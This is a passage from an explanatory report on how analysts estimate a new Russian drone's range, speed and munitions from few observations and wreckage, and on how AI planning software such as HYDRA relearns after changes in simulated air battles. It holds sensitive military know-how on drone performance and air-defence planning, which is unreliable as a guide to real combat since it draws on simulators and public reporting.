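If the longest of twenty flights is also 800 km, the estimate falls to 840 km and the upper limit to 800/0.05^(1/20), or about 930 km. The sixteen additional flights lower the upper limit by about 760 km, even though none of them exceeded 800 km.

These estimates depend on the owner sometimes using the drone's full range. Suppose the true range is 1,500 km, but the owner never sends the drone beyond 800 km. The formula gives an upper limit of 930 km after twenty flights and 824 km after a hundred. More data makes the staff surer of a wrong answer, because the formula is estimating the longest mission the owner is willing to order. The owner may be concealing the drone's range, or the worthwhile targets may all lie within 800 km, or the control link may fail beyond that. Defenders cause a similar error when they shoot drones down on the way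 to their targets.

A single track of 255 km would show that the new drone can reach a depot 250 km behind the front. Shorter flights can make an attack on the depot look less likely, but they can't rule it out. If the drone has made only four flights, and the longest ended 210 km from the front, the estimate of its maximum range is about 260 km, with an upper limit of about 440 km. This hardly improves on the estimate of 180 to 450 km that analysts had before the first flight.

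### The Geran-4's growing range

Ukraine had this problem in the summer of 2026. *The Russians have been launching new "Geran-4" jet drones over Ukraine* (Kravchenko, 2026) reported GUR's first published figures for the jet-powered Geran-4, which gave a range of up to 450 km. Until August, Ukrainian sources put the usual operating range of Russia's jet drones at about 500 km, according to tportal's *Nova prijetnja za cijelu Ukrajinu*. If an analyst had applied the formula to a hundred flights, the longest being 500 km, the 95% upper limit would have been 515 km.

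Then, in mid-August, a jet drone from Crimea flew between 850 and 920 km to western Ukraine. tportal puts the straight-line distance at just over 720 km. A staff that entered the straight-line figure in a threat library would underestimate how far the drone could fly on a direct route. On 28 August another flew about 960 km to Volyn, in the north-west, before Ukrainian air defences shot it down. Glavcom's *Реактивний «шахед» встановив рекорд дальності польоту*, relaying a Telegram channel's analysis, identifies it as a Geran-4. The channel had assumed a range of about 550 km and thought that flying at 5,000 to 7,000 m could nearly double it.

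In October the Russians sent several dozen more. Interfax-Ukraine's *Flash* reports Beskrestnov's figures of 820 km to Lviv and 880 km to Lutsk, at 5–6 km altitude and an average of 320–380 km/h. He thought the Russians might have lightened the warhead. A Russian regional outlet has since claimed a flight of more than 1,400 km, including six circuits of Lviv (Mosregtoday's *«Герань-4» побила рекорд*). It cites unnamed monitoring channels and has a motive to exaggerate, so the figure is at best a claim to check.

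Nobody outside Russia knows whether the drone could do this in May. Its builders may have changed it over the summer, or its operators may just have flown it higher with a lighter load. Either way, the uniform assumption had failed. Analysts also can't correct the estimate by adding the new flights to the formula, because newspapers report record flights and ignore ordinary ones. The published distances are therefore the longest in a much larger sample, and analysts can't use the formula without knowing how large that sample is.

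### Munitions and the rule of three

A drone either carries a given weapon on a flight or does not. One reliable sighting therefore proves that the weapon is in use, with no need to average several observations. It is harder to tell whether the drone also uses weapons that nobody has seen.

Let p be the share of flights that carry a particular munition, such as an anti-aircraft missile. The chance that none of n independent flights carries it is (1 − p)^n. The largest p compatible with such a record at the 95% level solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and is close to 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After thirty flights without the missile, up to about 10% of flights could still carry it (9.5% by the exact formula). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 flights without the missile.

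The table compares the three quantities, using the examples above.

| Flights observed | Standard error of cruising speed | Upper limit on range if the longest flight is 800 km | Upper limit on share of flights with an unseen weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 km/h | 16,000 km | 95% |
| 4 | 7.5 km/h | 1,690 km | 53% |
| 9 | 5 km/h | 1,120 km | 28% |
| 20 | 3.4 km/h | 930 km | 14% |
| 30 | 2.7 km/h | 880 km | 10% |
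| 100 | 1.5 km/h | 820 km | 3% |

One flight is enough to estimate the speed well enough for planning, but the range and weapons remain almost unknown. After about twenty flights, the range estimates also look good, but they are only as reliable as the assumption about missions.

The figures in the munitions column are also optimistic, because a flight counts only if observers could see what the drone carried. If they could see this on only ten of the thirty flights, the limit rises to 26%. Even a clear photograph may not be enough to identify the warhead of a Geran-2, the propeller-driven model. Fenix Insight's *Development of the Shahed and Geran series* counts up to eight different warheads inside the same external shape, and H I Sutton's *Russian Geran Shahed Drones* notes that some can be seen only by opening the wreck. The flights also have to be a fair sample of the drone's missions,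 so thirty raids on power stations are poor evidence of what it will carry against helicopters.

The list of weapons can also grow, and the rule of three doesn't help with a weapon that nobody thought to look for. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a think-tank history of the series, records Gerans carrying the R-60 air-to-air missile, the shoulder-launched Verba anti-aircraft missile and anti-tank mines from 2025. In March 2026 observers saw a Geran with two small remotely piloted drones on its back. Within four months of the first R-60, some Gerans were carrying dummy missiles, so observers could no longer be sure that a missile they saw was real.

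### What physics adds

A prior is what analysts believe about a quantity before they observe it, written as a range of values with probabilities. For an aircraft, much of the prior can come from physics, and it is most useful where observation is weakest. For example, observed flights can only raise the minimum estimate of an aircraft's range, but analysts can calculate a maximum from the energy on board.

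For a battery-powered drone the calculation is short. In level flight the wings support the weight, m × g, and the drag is that weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. The battery holds energy E, of which a share η reaches the air as thrust. Distance is energy divided by force:

R = η × E × (L/D)/(m × g)

A 10 kg drone with a 4 kg battery that stores 250 watt-hours per kilogram carries 3.6 million joules. It can fly about 220 km if its propulsion efficiency (η) is 0.6 and its lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) is 10, or about 410 km with very generous values of 0.75 and 15. An analyst who has weighed the drone and its battery can therefore rule out a range of 600 km before the first flight, unless the battery stores much more energy per kilogram.

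Analysts can estimate the range of a drone with a fuel-burning engine by multiplying its endurance by its speed. ArmyInform gives the Geran-5 an endurance of about two hours, which at 450–600 km/h comes to between 900 and 1,200 km. GUR published a range of up to 950 km, which must assume some altitude and load. Air at an altitude of 5.5 km is little more than half as dense as at sea level, so a sound estimate for a low-flying Geran-4 could still fall far short of the distance the drone flew in August.

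Engine thrust also gives a rough estimate of top speed. At full speed in level flight, thrust equals drag, and drag grows roughly with the square of the speed. OSMP, an online archive of munitions photographs, lists an engine from Geran-5 wreckage with about 200 kg of thrust, against about 80 kg for the Geran-3's engine. If the two airframes had the same drag at a given speed, the Geran-5 would be √(200/80), or about 1.6 times as fast. GUR's figure of 370 km/h for the Geran-3 gives about 585 km/h for the Geran-5. CSIS puts the Geran-3's top speed at 300 mph, about 480 km/h, which gives about 760 km/h. These estimates are far apart and the airframes differ, but an interceptor designer would have learned from them in January that 600 km/h might not be the limit. Neither estimate reaches 1,000 km/h, but if the manoeuvres that Beskrestnov described included dives, gravity would have added to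 the drone's speed.

Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so a drone that is 25% heavier has to fly about 12% faster to stay up with the same wings at the same angle. A small-winged drone that can fly slowly is therefore not carrying much. This rules out the heaviest munitions but leaves many lighter ones.

The estimates of speed, range and warhead weight also depend on each other. Beskrestnov told 24 Kanal that a faster jet Shahed burns more fuel, which leaves it with a smaller charge or a shorter range. Sutton notes that the Geran-2's warhead can grow from 50 to 90 kg if the drone carries less fuel. A threat library that stores the highest speed, longest flight and heaviest warhead in separate fields may therefore describe a combination that no drone can achieve. It would be better to store the values together, such as 880 km with a light warhead at 350 km/h.

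By themselves, the four flights with a longest distance of 800 km allowed a range of up to 1,690 km. Prior knowledge of the vehicle can narrow that estimate. If the size of the fuel tank rules out anything above 1,100 km, and analysts consider all values below that equally likely before the flights, then after the four flights there is about an even chance that the range is under 900 km. If instead the tank allows 1,500 km and none of twenty flights has gone beyond 800 km, the owner may be deliberately keeping flights short of the vehicle's full range.

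A prior that is too narrow can also do damage. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a prior, multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the new evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays there. A planner that gave zero probability to a missile on a Magura boat would still have done so after the May 2024 footage, whereas one that started at one in a thousand could have raised its estimate. Zero is safe only for what is physically impossible, and analysts need to be sure of the vehicle's mass and battery before they use it.

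### Recovered wreckage

Many of these calculations need inputs that radar cannot measure but wreckage can supply. An examiner can identify the engine, measure the tank and open the warhead. Investigators need very few specimens to recognise a change. Conflict Armament Research (2023), an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined the remains of two Geran-2s in July 2023. It compared them with earlier drones and concluded that Russia had begun to build its own version of the Shahed.

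How much a wreck reveals depends on its condition. A jet-powered drone that hit Kyiv in June 2025 was in small pieces, and the analysts in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new jet-powered Shahed drone hits Kyiv for the first time* (2025) could not tell whether it was an imported Shahed-238 or a Russian copy. The same report lists the engine of the Russian version, the Geran-3, as probably an Iranian Tolou. By September GUR had identified the engine as a Chinese Telefly JT80, so anyone who had calculated range from the Iranian engine's fuel consumption would have had to redo the calculation.

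The Geran-5 shows how analysts refine their estimates as they get specimens. On 11 January 2026, GUR announced the drone's first use and gave a length of about 6 m, a wingspan of up to 5.5 m, a 90 kg warhead and a declared range of about 1,000 km (ArmyInform's *Enemy used Geran-5 UAV for the first time* (2026)). Eight days later, GUR had a parts list, the engine's thrust and a range of up to 950 km. The range had barely changed, but GUR later put the wingspan at 3.2 m, so its first wingspan figure could have been more than 70% too large.

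Ukraine had better luck in autumn 2026, when a new variant, the K5-K, came down almost intact in a field. According to UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 were manufactured*, GUR's specialists found that it was 4 m long, compared with 6.5 m for the earlier version, and had a 3 m wingspan. They identified the engine as a TRD-200, which Russia assembles from Chinese components. They also found a thermobaric warhead, which kills mainly by blast and heat, and a camera system called Susanin, which keeps the drone on its route by comparing the ground below with stored images. A radar track would have revealed none of this except perhaps the size.

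GUR also published a cruising speed above 450 km/h, up to 1,000 km/h in certain manoeuvres, and an unchanged range of 1,000 km. Speed can't be measured from a downed drone, so at least the 1,000 km/h figure probably comes from tracks like those Beskrestnov had described. The range is harder to assess, because a fuselage 2.5 m shorter would normally hold less fuel and the published account doesn't give the tank volume needed to check how the range stayed the same. GUR may well have measured the tank, but it also publishes these reports to press for tighter sanctions on components, and it doesn't need to explain the range figure to do that.

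One K5-K is nearly enough to measure the wings, which are presumably much the same on every aircraft. The warhead can vary from flight to flight, so the K5-K in the field shows only what that one aircraft carried. Engines can vary too. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Releases Data on Russia’s New ‘Geran-4’ Jet Drone* reports that GUR found two different Chinese turbojets in the Geran-4, so examiners who had opened only one drone would have missed one of them.

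### The MiG-25

The best-known case of a physical inspection overturning conclusions drawn from years of sightings involves a crewed aircraft, the Soviet MiG-25. Western analysts had watched it from a distance since the 1960s and feared it could outperform their own fighters. On 6 September 1976, the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew one to Hakodate, Japan, and asked for asylum. Japanese and American specialists then took the aircraft apart.

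Time's *Intelligence Bonanza or Bust*, published that autumn, reports that the American experts studied the aircraft for three weeks and were surprised by how crude it was. Its radar and targeting electronics were obsolescent. Its maximum range was 1,200 miles, against 2,100 for the American F-4 Phantom, though such figures depend heavily on speed and extra fuel tanks. Santa Clara University's *Overestimating the Rivals*, a historical exhibit, adds that the builders used steel and a nickel-steel alloy, which made it very heavy and much less manoeuvrable than analysts had thought.

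The sightings were right about the MiG-25's speed, since it was one of the fastest military aircraft ever to enter service. But analysts misjudged its mass, which photographs don't show. An aircraft turns by producing more lift than its weight. If its wings can produce 100 tonnes of lift, a 20-tonne aircraft can turn at five times the force of gravity, but a 30-tonne aircraft can reach only 3.3 times. Analysts who assume an aircraft is lighter than it is will therefore overestimate how sharply it can turn. Weighing the aircraft would correct the mistake in an afternoon, but another hundred photographs would not, because analysts would apply the same assumed weight to each one.

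Examining a single aircraft has limits. Belenko's MiG-25 was an early version, according to Time, so its old electronics were weak evidence about those still being produced. Inspecting a parked aircraft also can't show how often its owner will use it or against what targets. Learning that takes many flights. The Americans could ask Belenko about it, but a captured drone has no pilot to question, although its memory may hold a route.

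### When a new variant appears

When a new variant appears, what has changed determines how much the earlier observations count. Suppose observers have seen thirty flights of an old variant and three of a new one, all without an anti-aircraft missile. If the new variant has only a different camera, analysts can pool all 33 flights, and the missile could be on up to about 9% of flights. If it has new mounting points, only the three new flights count, and the limit rises to 63%. Analysts who are unsure can give each old flight half weight. That gives the equivalent of 18 flights and a limit of 15%, though the choice of half is a judgment.

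A drone's longest observed flight may not even set a minimum range for its successor. Sutton gives the propeller-driven Geran-2 an operational range of 2,500 km, while GUR gives the Geran-3 up to 1,000 km. The jet engine made the drone faster but cut its range by more than half. With the K5-K, however, Ukrainian analysts could reuse much of what they already knew. Its electronics matched those of the latest Geran-4s and its warhead weighed the same as the earlier Geran-5's, so they mainly had to learn how the new airframe flew.

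The count of encounters will soon restart with the Geran-6. In UA.News' *Russia Tests the Geran-6 Jet Drone*, a Ukrainian member of parliament, citing intelligence, says that Russia is test-flying the drone with a larger warhead and a speed of up to 1,000 km/h. For now, these second-hand claims can serve only as a prior estimate.

Resetting the count is harder when nobody has announced the variant. On 16 October 2026, open-source observers published a map of drones over northern Ukraine that showed one flying at 487 km/h and another at 760 km/h (UA.News' *Russian Geran-5 drones could have reached speeds of up to 800 km/h*). They suspected an upgraded Geran-5 but could not confirm it. The K5-K had entered use a few weeks earlier, so the map may have shown two variants, or one variant at two throttle settings. Averaging the tracks would give about 620 km/h, which was neither drone's speed.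 Analysts would do better to keep the tracks in separate files until a wreck or a clear photograph shows which drone made which track.

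## How planning software relearns over repeated battles

Analysts revise a new drone's performance figures by hand as tracking data and wreckage come in. Planning software can do some of this work by predicting how a battle will go, comparing the prediction with the outcome, and changing whichever figure seems to have caused the error. Researchers test such software in games and combat simulators, where they can alter an enemy weapon without warning and count how many battles it takes for the plans to work again.

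### SAIL-ON and Scenario Zero

Much of this research comes from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Novelty here means a change in the world that breaks an assumption in the software's model of it. The software must detect that something has changed, characterise the change by working out what it is, and accommodate it by performing well anyway. For example, a planner that cancels every mission after its first unexpected loss has detected a change but has not characterised or accommodated it.

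Such a test means little if developers know the change in advance, because they can program the right response. *Generating novelty in open world multi agent strategic board games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a Monopoly simulator that SAIL-ON used to evaluate outside teams. The simulator is separate from the teams' game-playing programs, so testers can introduce changes the developers did not anticipate, such as extra dice.

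*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a simulated air strike called Scenario Zero. An AI-controlled fighter jet has to destroy an enemy ammunition store while avoiding two nearby surface-to-air missile launchers. At first the missiles have a fixed range, and the jet succeeds. Then the testers increase the range, and a missile shoots the jet down on its way to the store. A planner with no way to detect the change keeps sending aircraft, and the launchers destroy those too.

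The weapon that changes in Scenario Zero is a ground-based missile launcher, but the same reasoning applies to drones. The planner stores the missile's range as a number, as a decision aid does for the drone near the fuel depot, and a single bad outcome can show that the number is too low. The drone's range is harder to learn because its crew can launch it from many places. Unless somebody saw the launch, the staff have to work out both where the drone came from and how far it can fly.

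Chadwick and colleagues score a battle 1 if the jet destroys the store without losses and within the time limit. The score is 0.5 if both the store and the aircraft survive, and 0 if the mission fails with losses or runs out of time. They treat a score of 0.5 as evidence that the software detected the change. That is generous, since a jet that turned back for another reason would get the same score.

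If the model allows for missiles that fly 50 km and one flies 51 km, that missile breaks an assumption, but probably no plan depends on the difference. For more serious tests, Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing the new range from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km for an easy test, 55 km for a medium one and 60 km for a hard one. The standard deviations are 2, 2.5 and 3 km, so the levels overlap slightly, and an "easy" missile would outrange a "medium" one about 6% of the time. Their first tests used fixed ranges instead.

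### The eight levels of novelty

A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels, according to what changes. The examples here are from Scenario Zero.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that have no goals of their own | An embassy stands near the target |
| 2. Agents | The attributes of something that pursues a goal | A launcher's missiles fly farther |
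| 3. Actions | What an agent can do | A launcher becomes mobile |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | A launcher now stands on more difficult terrain |
| 5. Interactions | How things affect one another | A compromised sensor sends the jet false data |
| 6. Rules | Conditions that apply to everyone | Nobody may fire in a certain zone |
| 7. Goals | What an agent is trying to achieve | A launcher's crew hunts the jet instead of guarding the store |
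| 8. Events | Developments that no agent in the scenario caused | An enemy fighter appears halfway through |

A change at a higher level is not necessarily harder to detect or adapt to, and some changes would fit more than one level. Research teams also vary the scheme. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), for example, calls the sixth level "environments" and lists interactions before relations.

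By this scheme, the anti-aircraft missiles on Ukraine's Magura boat were a level 2 change. If an enemy who had used a drone only against power stations began sending it against fuel depots, that would be level 7. The staff might see the same burning depot whether the drone's range or its owner's goals had changed, but only a change in range calls for a new range in the threat library.

### How HYDRA repairs its model

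HYDRA (Hypothesis-Guided Model Revision over Multiple Aligned Representations) is a planning system that can change its own model after a battle. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in a pole-balancing problem, a version of Angry Birds and a Minecraft task. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) adapts it for air strikes. Its historical example of the problem is the American U-2 spy plane that Soviet air defences shot down when its operators believed it was out of reach.

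Before each battle, HYDRA combines a surveillance drone's observations of the enemy with a model that engineers wrote by hand to describe how the simulated world works. The model is in PDDL+, a planning language that can represent both yes-or-no facts, such as whether a launcher is intact, and continuous quantities, such as an aircraft's position. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that, according to the model, would destroy the target. The simulator then runs the battle, and HYDRA compares the outcome with the model's prediction.

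The comparison produces an inconsistency score, C. In its general form, the score adds up the differences between the observed and expected states for every aircraft or other agent at every step i:

C = Σ_agents Σ_i γ^i × ‖observed state − expected state‖

The double bars stand for the distance between the two states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight because a small early error grows as the battle goes on. With γ = 0.9, a difference at step 10 counts for about a third of its size. A score of zero means the model predicted everything correctly.

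Chao and colleagues had to simplify this for air combat. Several aircraft act at once in continuous time, so the intermediate states in the simulator never exactly match those in the plan, even when nothing has changed. Their version therefore compares only the end of the battle, including news reports that arrive afterwards, with the expected end. They also weighted each kind of difference. An unexpectedly destroyed aircraft adds 10 points, much more than an error about a target's strength.

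If the score exceeds a threshold, HYDRA searches for a repair. It makes one small change to the model, such as increasing an enemy missile's range by one grid cell, and predicts the battle again using the plan the aircraft flew. If the new prediction is closer to what happened, it records the change as the best so far. Then it undoes the change and tries another. When several repairs fit equally well, it chooses the one that alters the model least.

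The search would take too long if HYDRA could alter everything in the model, so the team limited it to five things. These are bad-weather zones, no-fly zones, whether a protected building is near a target, each enemy unit's missile range, and how much damage an enemy unit can take.

### One repair by hand

Suppose the model gives an enemy launcher a range of two cells. The planner sends two aircraft on a route that passes three cells from the launcher and predicts that they will destroy the target and both return. Instead, the launcher shoots down both aircraft, and the target survives. At 10 points for each aircraft and 1 for the target, the inconsistency score is 21. If the threshold is 5, this score triggers the search.

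| Change to the model | New prediction for the same plan | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both aircraft return, target destroyed | 21 |
| Missile range −1 cell | Both aircraft return, target destroyed | 21 |
| Stronger target | Both aircraft return, target survives | 20 |
| Storm on the route | Both aircraft turn back, target survives | 20 |
| Missile range +1 cell | Both aircraft lost, target survives | 0 |
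| Missile range +2 cells | Both aircraft lost, target survives | 0 |

Increasing the range by one cell or by two explains the battle equally well, so HYDRA makes the smaller change and sets the range to three cells. The next plan keeps the aircraft at least four cells away.

The losses at three cells show only that the missile's range is at least three cells. If the range is exactly three, the software has recovered after one battle. But if the range is five and the planner always takes the shortest route that is safe according to its model, it will lose two more aircraft at four cells and another two at five. The software then needs three battles and six lost aircraft to learn the range.

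Larger steps would save aircraft in that case, but they could cause an error that is much harder for the software to correct. Suppose the true range is three cells and the repair sets it to six. The aircraft now stay at least seven cells away, and all of them return, as the model predicts. The score stays at zero, so no new search starts, even though the planner may be making long detours or giving up on targets it could reach. Finding the error would require sending an aircraft, preferably an unmanned one, into an area that the model marks as dangerous.

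### Results over 20 battles

Chao and colleagues tested HYDRA in campaigns of 20 battles. The aircraft, which included F-35s, had to destroy a radar station near a missile launcher. Other enemy sites on the map included more radars, a command post and a supply depot. The testers introduced a change at a randomly chosen battle, and HYDRA had no information about its type, size or timing.

For comparison, the researchers ran a baseline planner that never changed its model. The paper describes this baseline in one place as HYDRA without detection and repair, and in another as the simulators' own default planner. Of the two simulators used, the more detailed one had more noise and chance events and showed the software less of the battlefield. The table gives results for the battles after the change.

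| Change | Detailed simulator: target destroyed, baseline | Detailed simulator: target destroyed, HYDRA | Detailed simulator: aircraft survived, HYDRA | Simpler simulator: target destroyed, HYDRA | Simpler simulator: aircraft survived, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 0% | 9% | 64% | 100% | 50% |
| Stronger target | 0% | 64% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
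| Protected building near target | 0% | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

In the simpler simulator, HYDRA needed only one repair to recover from every change except severe weather, which took three. The search took between 7 and 74 seconds on an ordinary six-core computer, and the missile-range repair was the slowest. Weather took more battles because a storm could be anywhere along the route, and each wrong guess about its location used up another mission. The team had to give HYDRA a memory of earlier guesses so that it would not repeat them.

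The figure for the protected building is low by design, not because HYDRA failed to learn. Chao and colleagues built HYDRA to abort the mission if an attack would endanger such a building, so the target was supposed to survive. In the detailed simulator, the baseline destroyed the protected building in every battle after the change, while HYDRA destroyed it in 5% of them.

The result was much worse for missile range, the change most like an unfamiliar drone's range. After the change, HYDRA destroyed the target in all the battles in the simpler simulator but in only 9% in the detailed one. It had still learned to lose fewer aircraft in the detailed simulator, where its aircraft survival rate was 64%, against 0% for the baseline. The team says its model did not yet cover all the random variation in the detailed simulator. That may explain much of the gap, but the paper doesn't separate this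 from the other differences between the simulators.

These percentages probably come from very few battles. In the detailed simulator, HYDRA destroyed the target in 78% of battles before the range changed. Seven successes in nine battles would give 78%, and one in the remaining 11 would give 9%. The results for each of the other changes also fit a single 20-battle campaign. If there was only one campaign per change, and the battles were independent, one success in 11 is compatible with a true success rate from almost zero to about 41%.

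HYDRA also raised false alarms. Before the missile range changed, it wrongly reported novelty in 22% of battles and missed the target in the same share. Before the target became stronger, both figures were 17%. HYDRA seems to have treated every ordinary failure as a change in the enemy. The baseline destroyed the target in every battle before these changes, so a force using HYDRA in this form would do worse than one using the baseline until something changed.

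Chance caused a different problem in the simpler simulator. After the repair, aircraft sometimes still flew within the missile's range. In half of these cases both survived, and in the other half the launcher shot down one while the other destroyed the target. HYDRA's model could not account for a missile that sometimes misses. When one aircraft was shot down, the model was wrong by one whether it predicted two survivors or, with a longer missile range, none. The inconsistency score stayed at 10, and no repair could reduce it. A model that stored a hit probability could have represented the misses, but estimating that probability would have taken many more battles.

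### When the wrong repair works

HYDRA can recover without identifying what changed. In one test in the simpler simulator, an enemy aircraft changed its patrol area, and in another, an advanced new enemy aircraft appeared. HYDRA's list of possible repairs covered neither change. Because it had lost aircraft and the target had survived, HYDRA increased the launcher's missile range in its model by one cell. The next route stayed farther from the launcher and happened to avoid the enemy aircraft too. HYDRA then destroyed the target in every battle, with an aircraft survival rate of 50%.

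By SAIL-ON's standards, the software had detected and partly accommodated the change but characterised it wrongly. The plan would work only until the enemy aircraft patrolled somewhere else. The false missile range would also remain in the model and could distort plans for other targets near the launcher. Chao and colleagues warn of a similar error when a target survives and all the aircraft return. HYDRA may raise its estimate of the target's strength, although the aircraft may have failed for another reason.

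A decision aid for the depot could make the same mistake. Suppose it predicts that the unfamiliar drone can fly no more than 200 km, but an attack sets the depot on fire. The drone may have a range of at least 250 km, it may have been launched from a boat or a hidden site much closer to the depot, or a different type of drone may have attacked. If the aid can revise only its range estimate, it will raise that estimate, and the commander may move supplies 100 km farther back even if the drone came from a nearby launch site that still needs to be found. The aid would be safer if it listed every explanation that fits and named the observation that would distinguish them, such as a radar track from earlier in the flight.

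### How many attempts other systems needed

HYDRA can find a repair after one battle because engineers have already built in a model of how missiles, aircraft and targets work, so it only has to find the number that is wrong. Software without such a model may need far more attempts, as two older test environments show.

In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a widely used reinforcement-learning method in a tiny grid world. The software had to pick up the right one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal. After 500,000 training steps, spread over almost 2,000 attempts, the team changed which key opened the door. Performance collapsed, and the software needed about 300,000 more steps to settle at a reward of 0.8, which was lower than before the change. At the average length of the earlier attempts, that is about 1,200 attempts, and an air force could not fly that many missions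 to correct one fact about a missile.

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, a system designed to reduce that number with a world model, a learned model of how actions change the environment. WorldCloner stores what it has learned as rules. Each rule gives the conditions under which an action has a certain effect, with a minimum and maximum for each numerical condition. If a new observation shows the same effect outside those limits, the system widens them. If the action has a different effect within the limits, the system splits the rule.

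In the missile example, a rule might set a launcher's range against aircraft at 0 to 50 km. After a single loss at 58 km, the system would widen that interval to 0 to 58 km, then retrain its planner mostly on missions simulated with the updated rules. The team reports that WorldCloner needed fewer real interactions than methods with a neural-network world model or no world model. But the launcher's actual range may be longer than 58 km, and a planner trained on the updated rules would treat 59 km as safe.

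Gamage and colleagues compared software with people. Their test, NovPhy, uses a clone of Angry Birds, in which players launch birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They applied eight changes, one for each level of novelty, to five kinds of physical problem. For example, they reversed gravity, made wooden balls magnetic or moved the slingshot to the other side. The 47 human volunteers were not experienced players and got only four tasks after each change, while the software got 40.

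People correctly detected a change in 96% of trials, usually in the first task. The best program at detection inferred a change from a drop in its own success rate. It detected the change in about 45% of trials and needed about eight tasks to do so. The testers told the learning programs when the change happened, so those programs didn't have to detect it. With the magnetic balls, two programs that had a component designed for adaptation eventually did slightly better than people. They passed 72% and 75% of their last 20 tasks, while people, who had only four tasks, passed 69% of their last two. After only four tasks, neither program had reached the human level.

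With reversed gravity, people passed 92% of their last two tasks, while none of the learning programs passed more than 1% of their last 20. The adaptive programs relied on a trajectory calculator that assumed normal gravity and that they could not change. HYDRA has the same limitation when its list of possible repairs does not cover a change. More attempts don't help if the faulty assumption is in a part of the software that the program cannot change.

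### Newer models and ARC-AGI-3

The results from NovPhy, NovGrid and WorldCloner are from 2022 and 2023, so they do not show what AI can do now. ARC-AGI-3, a more current benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well AI systems learn in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best score for a leading AI model was about 0.5%, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July the foundation reported a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

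In September 2026, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This is the score to compare with the earlier ones because it comes from the standard harness. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which included features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working context. The score therefore depends partly on the software around the model, just as the NovPhy programs' scores depended partly on their trajectory calculator.

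ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, so the NovPhy results are not good evidence that AI in general adapts much more slowly than people. The rise also suggests a way around HYDRA's fixed list. A general model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game might propose a change that engineers left off the list, such as a missile on a boat that previously carried only explosives. A planner could then check whether that change would explain the battle. But the scores do not show how well a model would do this in combat, where several explanations may fit and a wrong guess can lead to the loss of an aircraft.

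### Why games and simulators cannot settle the question

Games and simulators make it easy to learn from repeated attempts. A player who fails can start the level again, and in HYDRA's campaigns the launcher kept its new range for the remaining battles. A real launcher may move after one engagement, and the next mission may have a different target, route and weather, so two losses may have different causes. The staff cannot replay either battle with one condition changed.

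Simulators also report outcomes that a real staff might not know. HYDRA's score is calculated from which aircraft survived, where they ended up and whether the target was destroyed. In war, a crew that loses contact with an unmanned aircraft may not know whether a missile, a jammer or an engine failure brought it down. If the staff record the wrong cause, the search will find a repair that fits that cause instead of the real one.

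HYDRA's test was also easier than it looks because the same team chose both the changes and the permitted repairs. The software wasn't told in advance that missile range would increase, but it had a setting for missile range and instructions to try increasing it. When the change involved enemy aircraft, which had no matching repair, the software succeeded only because increasing the missile-range setting produced a useful detour. A stricter test would have one team finalize the list of repairs before another team chose the changes.

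The drop from 100% to 9% after the increase in missile range occurred between two simulators that both omit much of real combat. Even an excellent score in the more detailed simulator would not show how often the software would succeed in war, for the same reasons that simulations cannot establish a new drone's range. A poor score is still informative, because if a planner keeps sending aircraft to the same launcher in a simulator, where it gets complete and immediate reports of every loss, there is little reason to expect it to do better with the partial reports of a real battle.

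## What changes when the opponent responds to the learner

The launcher in HYDRA's tests never responded to the planner's new routes. A real crew that noticed aircraft passing just out of reach could move the launcher closer to their route. The planner's repair would then fail because using it had prompted the crew to move, and the crew could respond to the next repair too.

### Natural and adversarial shifts

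*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) distinguishes two settings in which software learns from repeated decisions. In the oblivious setting, such as weather prediction, events do not depend on what the learner does. In the adaptive setting, such as the stock market, an adversary can react to the learner and try to mislead it. Winter fog that blurs a drone classifier's pictures causes a natural distribution shift, because the fog would have come anyway. The shift is adversarial if the enemy repaints its drones because the classifier has been recognising them.

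A response to the defenders can look the same in the records as a change with another cause. If the share of drones that fly at night rises from 10% to 60% in November, the cause may be the shorter days or the defenders' success in daylight. Comparing sectors can help show which. If the share rose only where the defenders had interceptors, and stayed at 10% in a neighbouring sector with the same weather and similar targets, the enemy was probably responding to the interceptors.

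How long a retrained model will last depends on why it had to be retrained. Pictures taken in fog remain useful all winter, but pictures of repainted drones stop being useful once the enemy sees that the classifier recognises the new paint and repaints them again.

### Strategic classification

Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a different result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school only until parents hear about the rule and buy books that nobody reads.

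The model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier. The Contestant studies it and may change its features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so it gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and does so only if the cost is below 2. The Jury scores a point when its verdict is right for the Contestant's original features.

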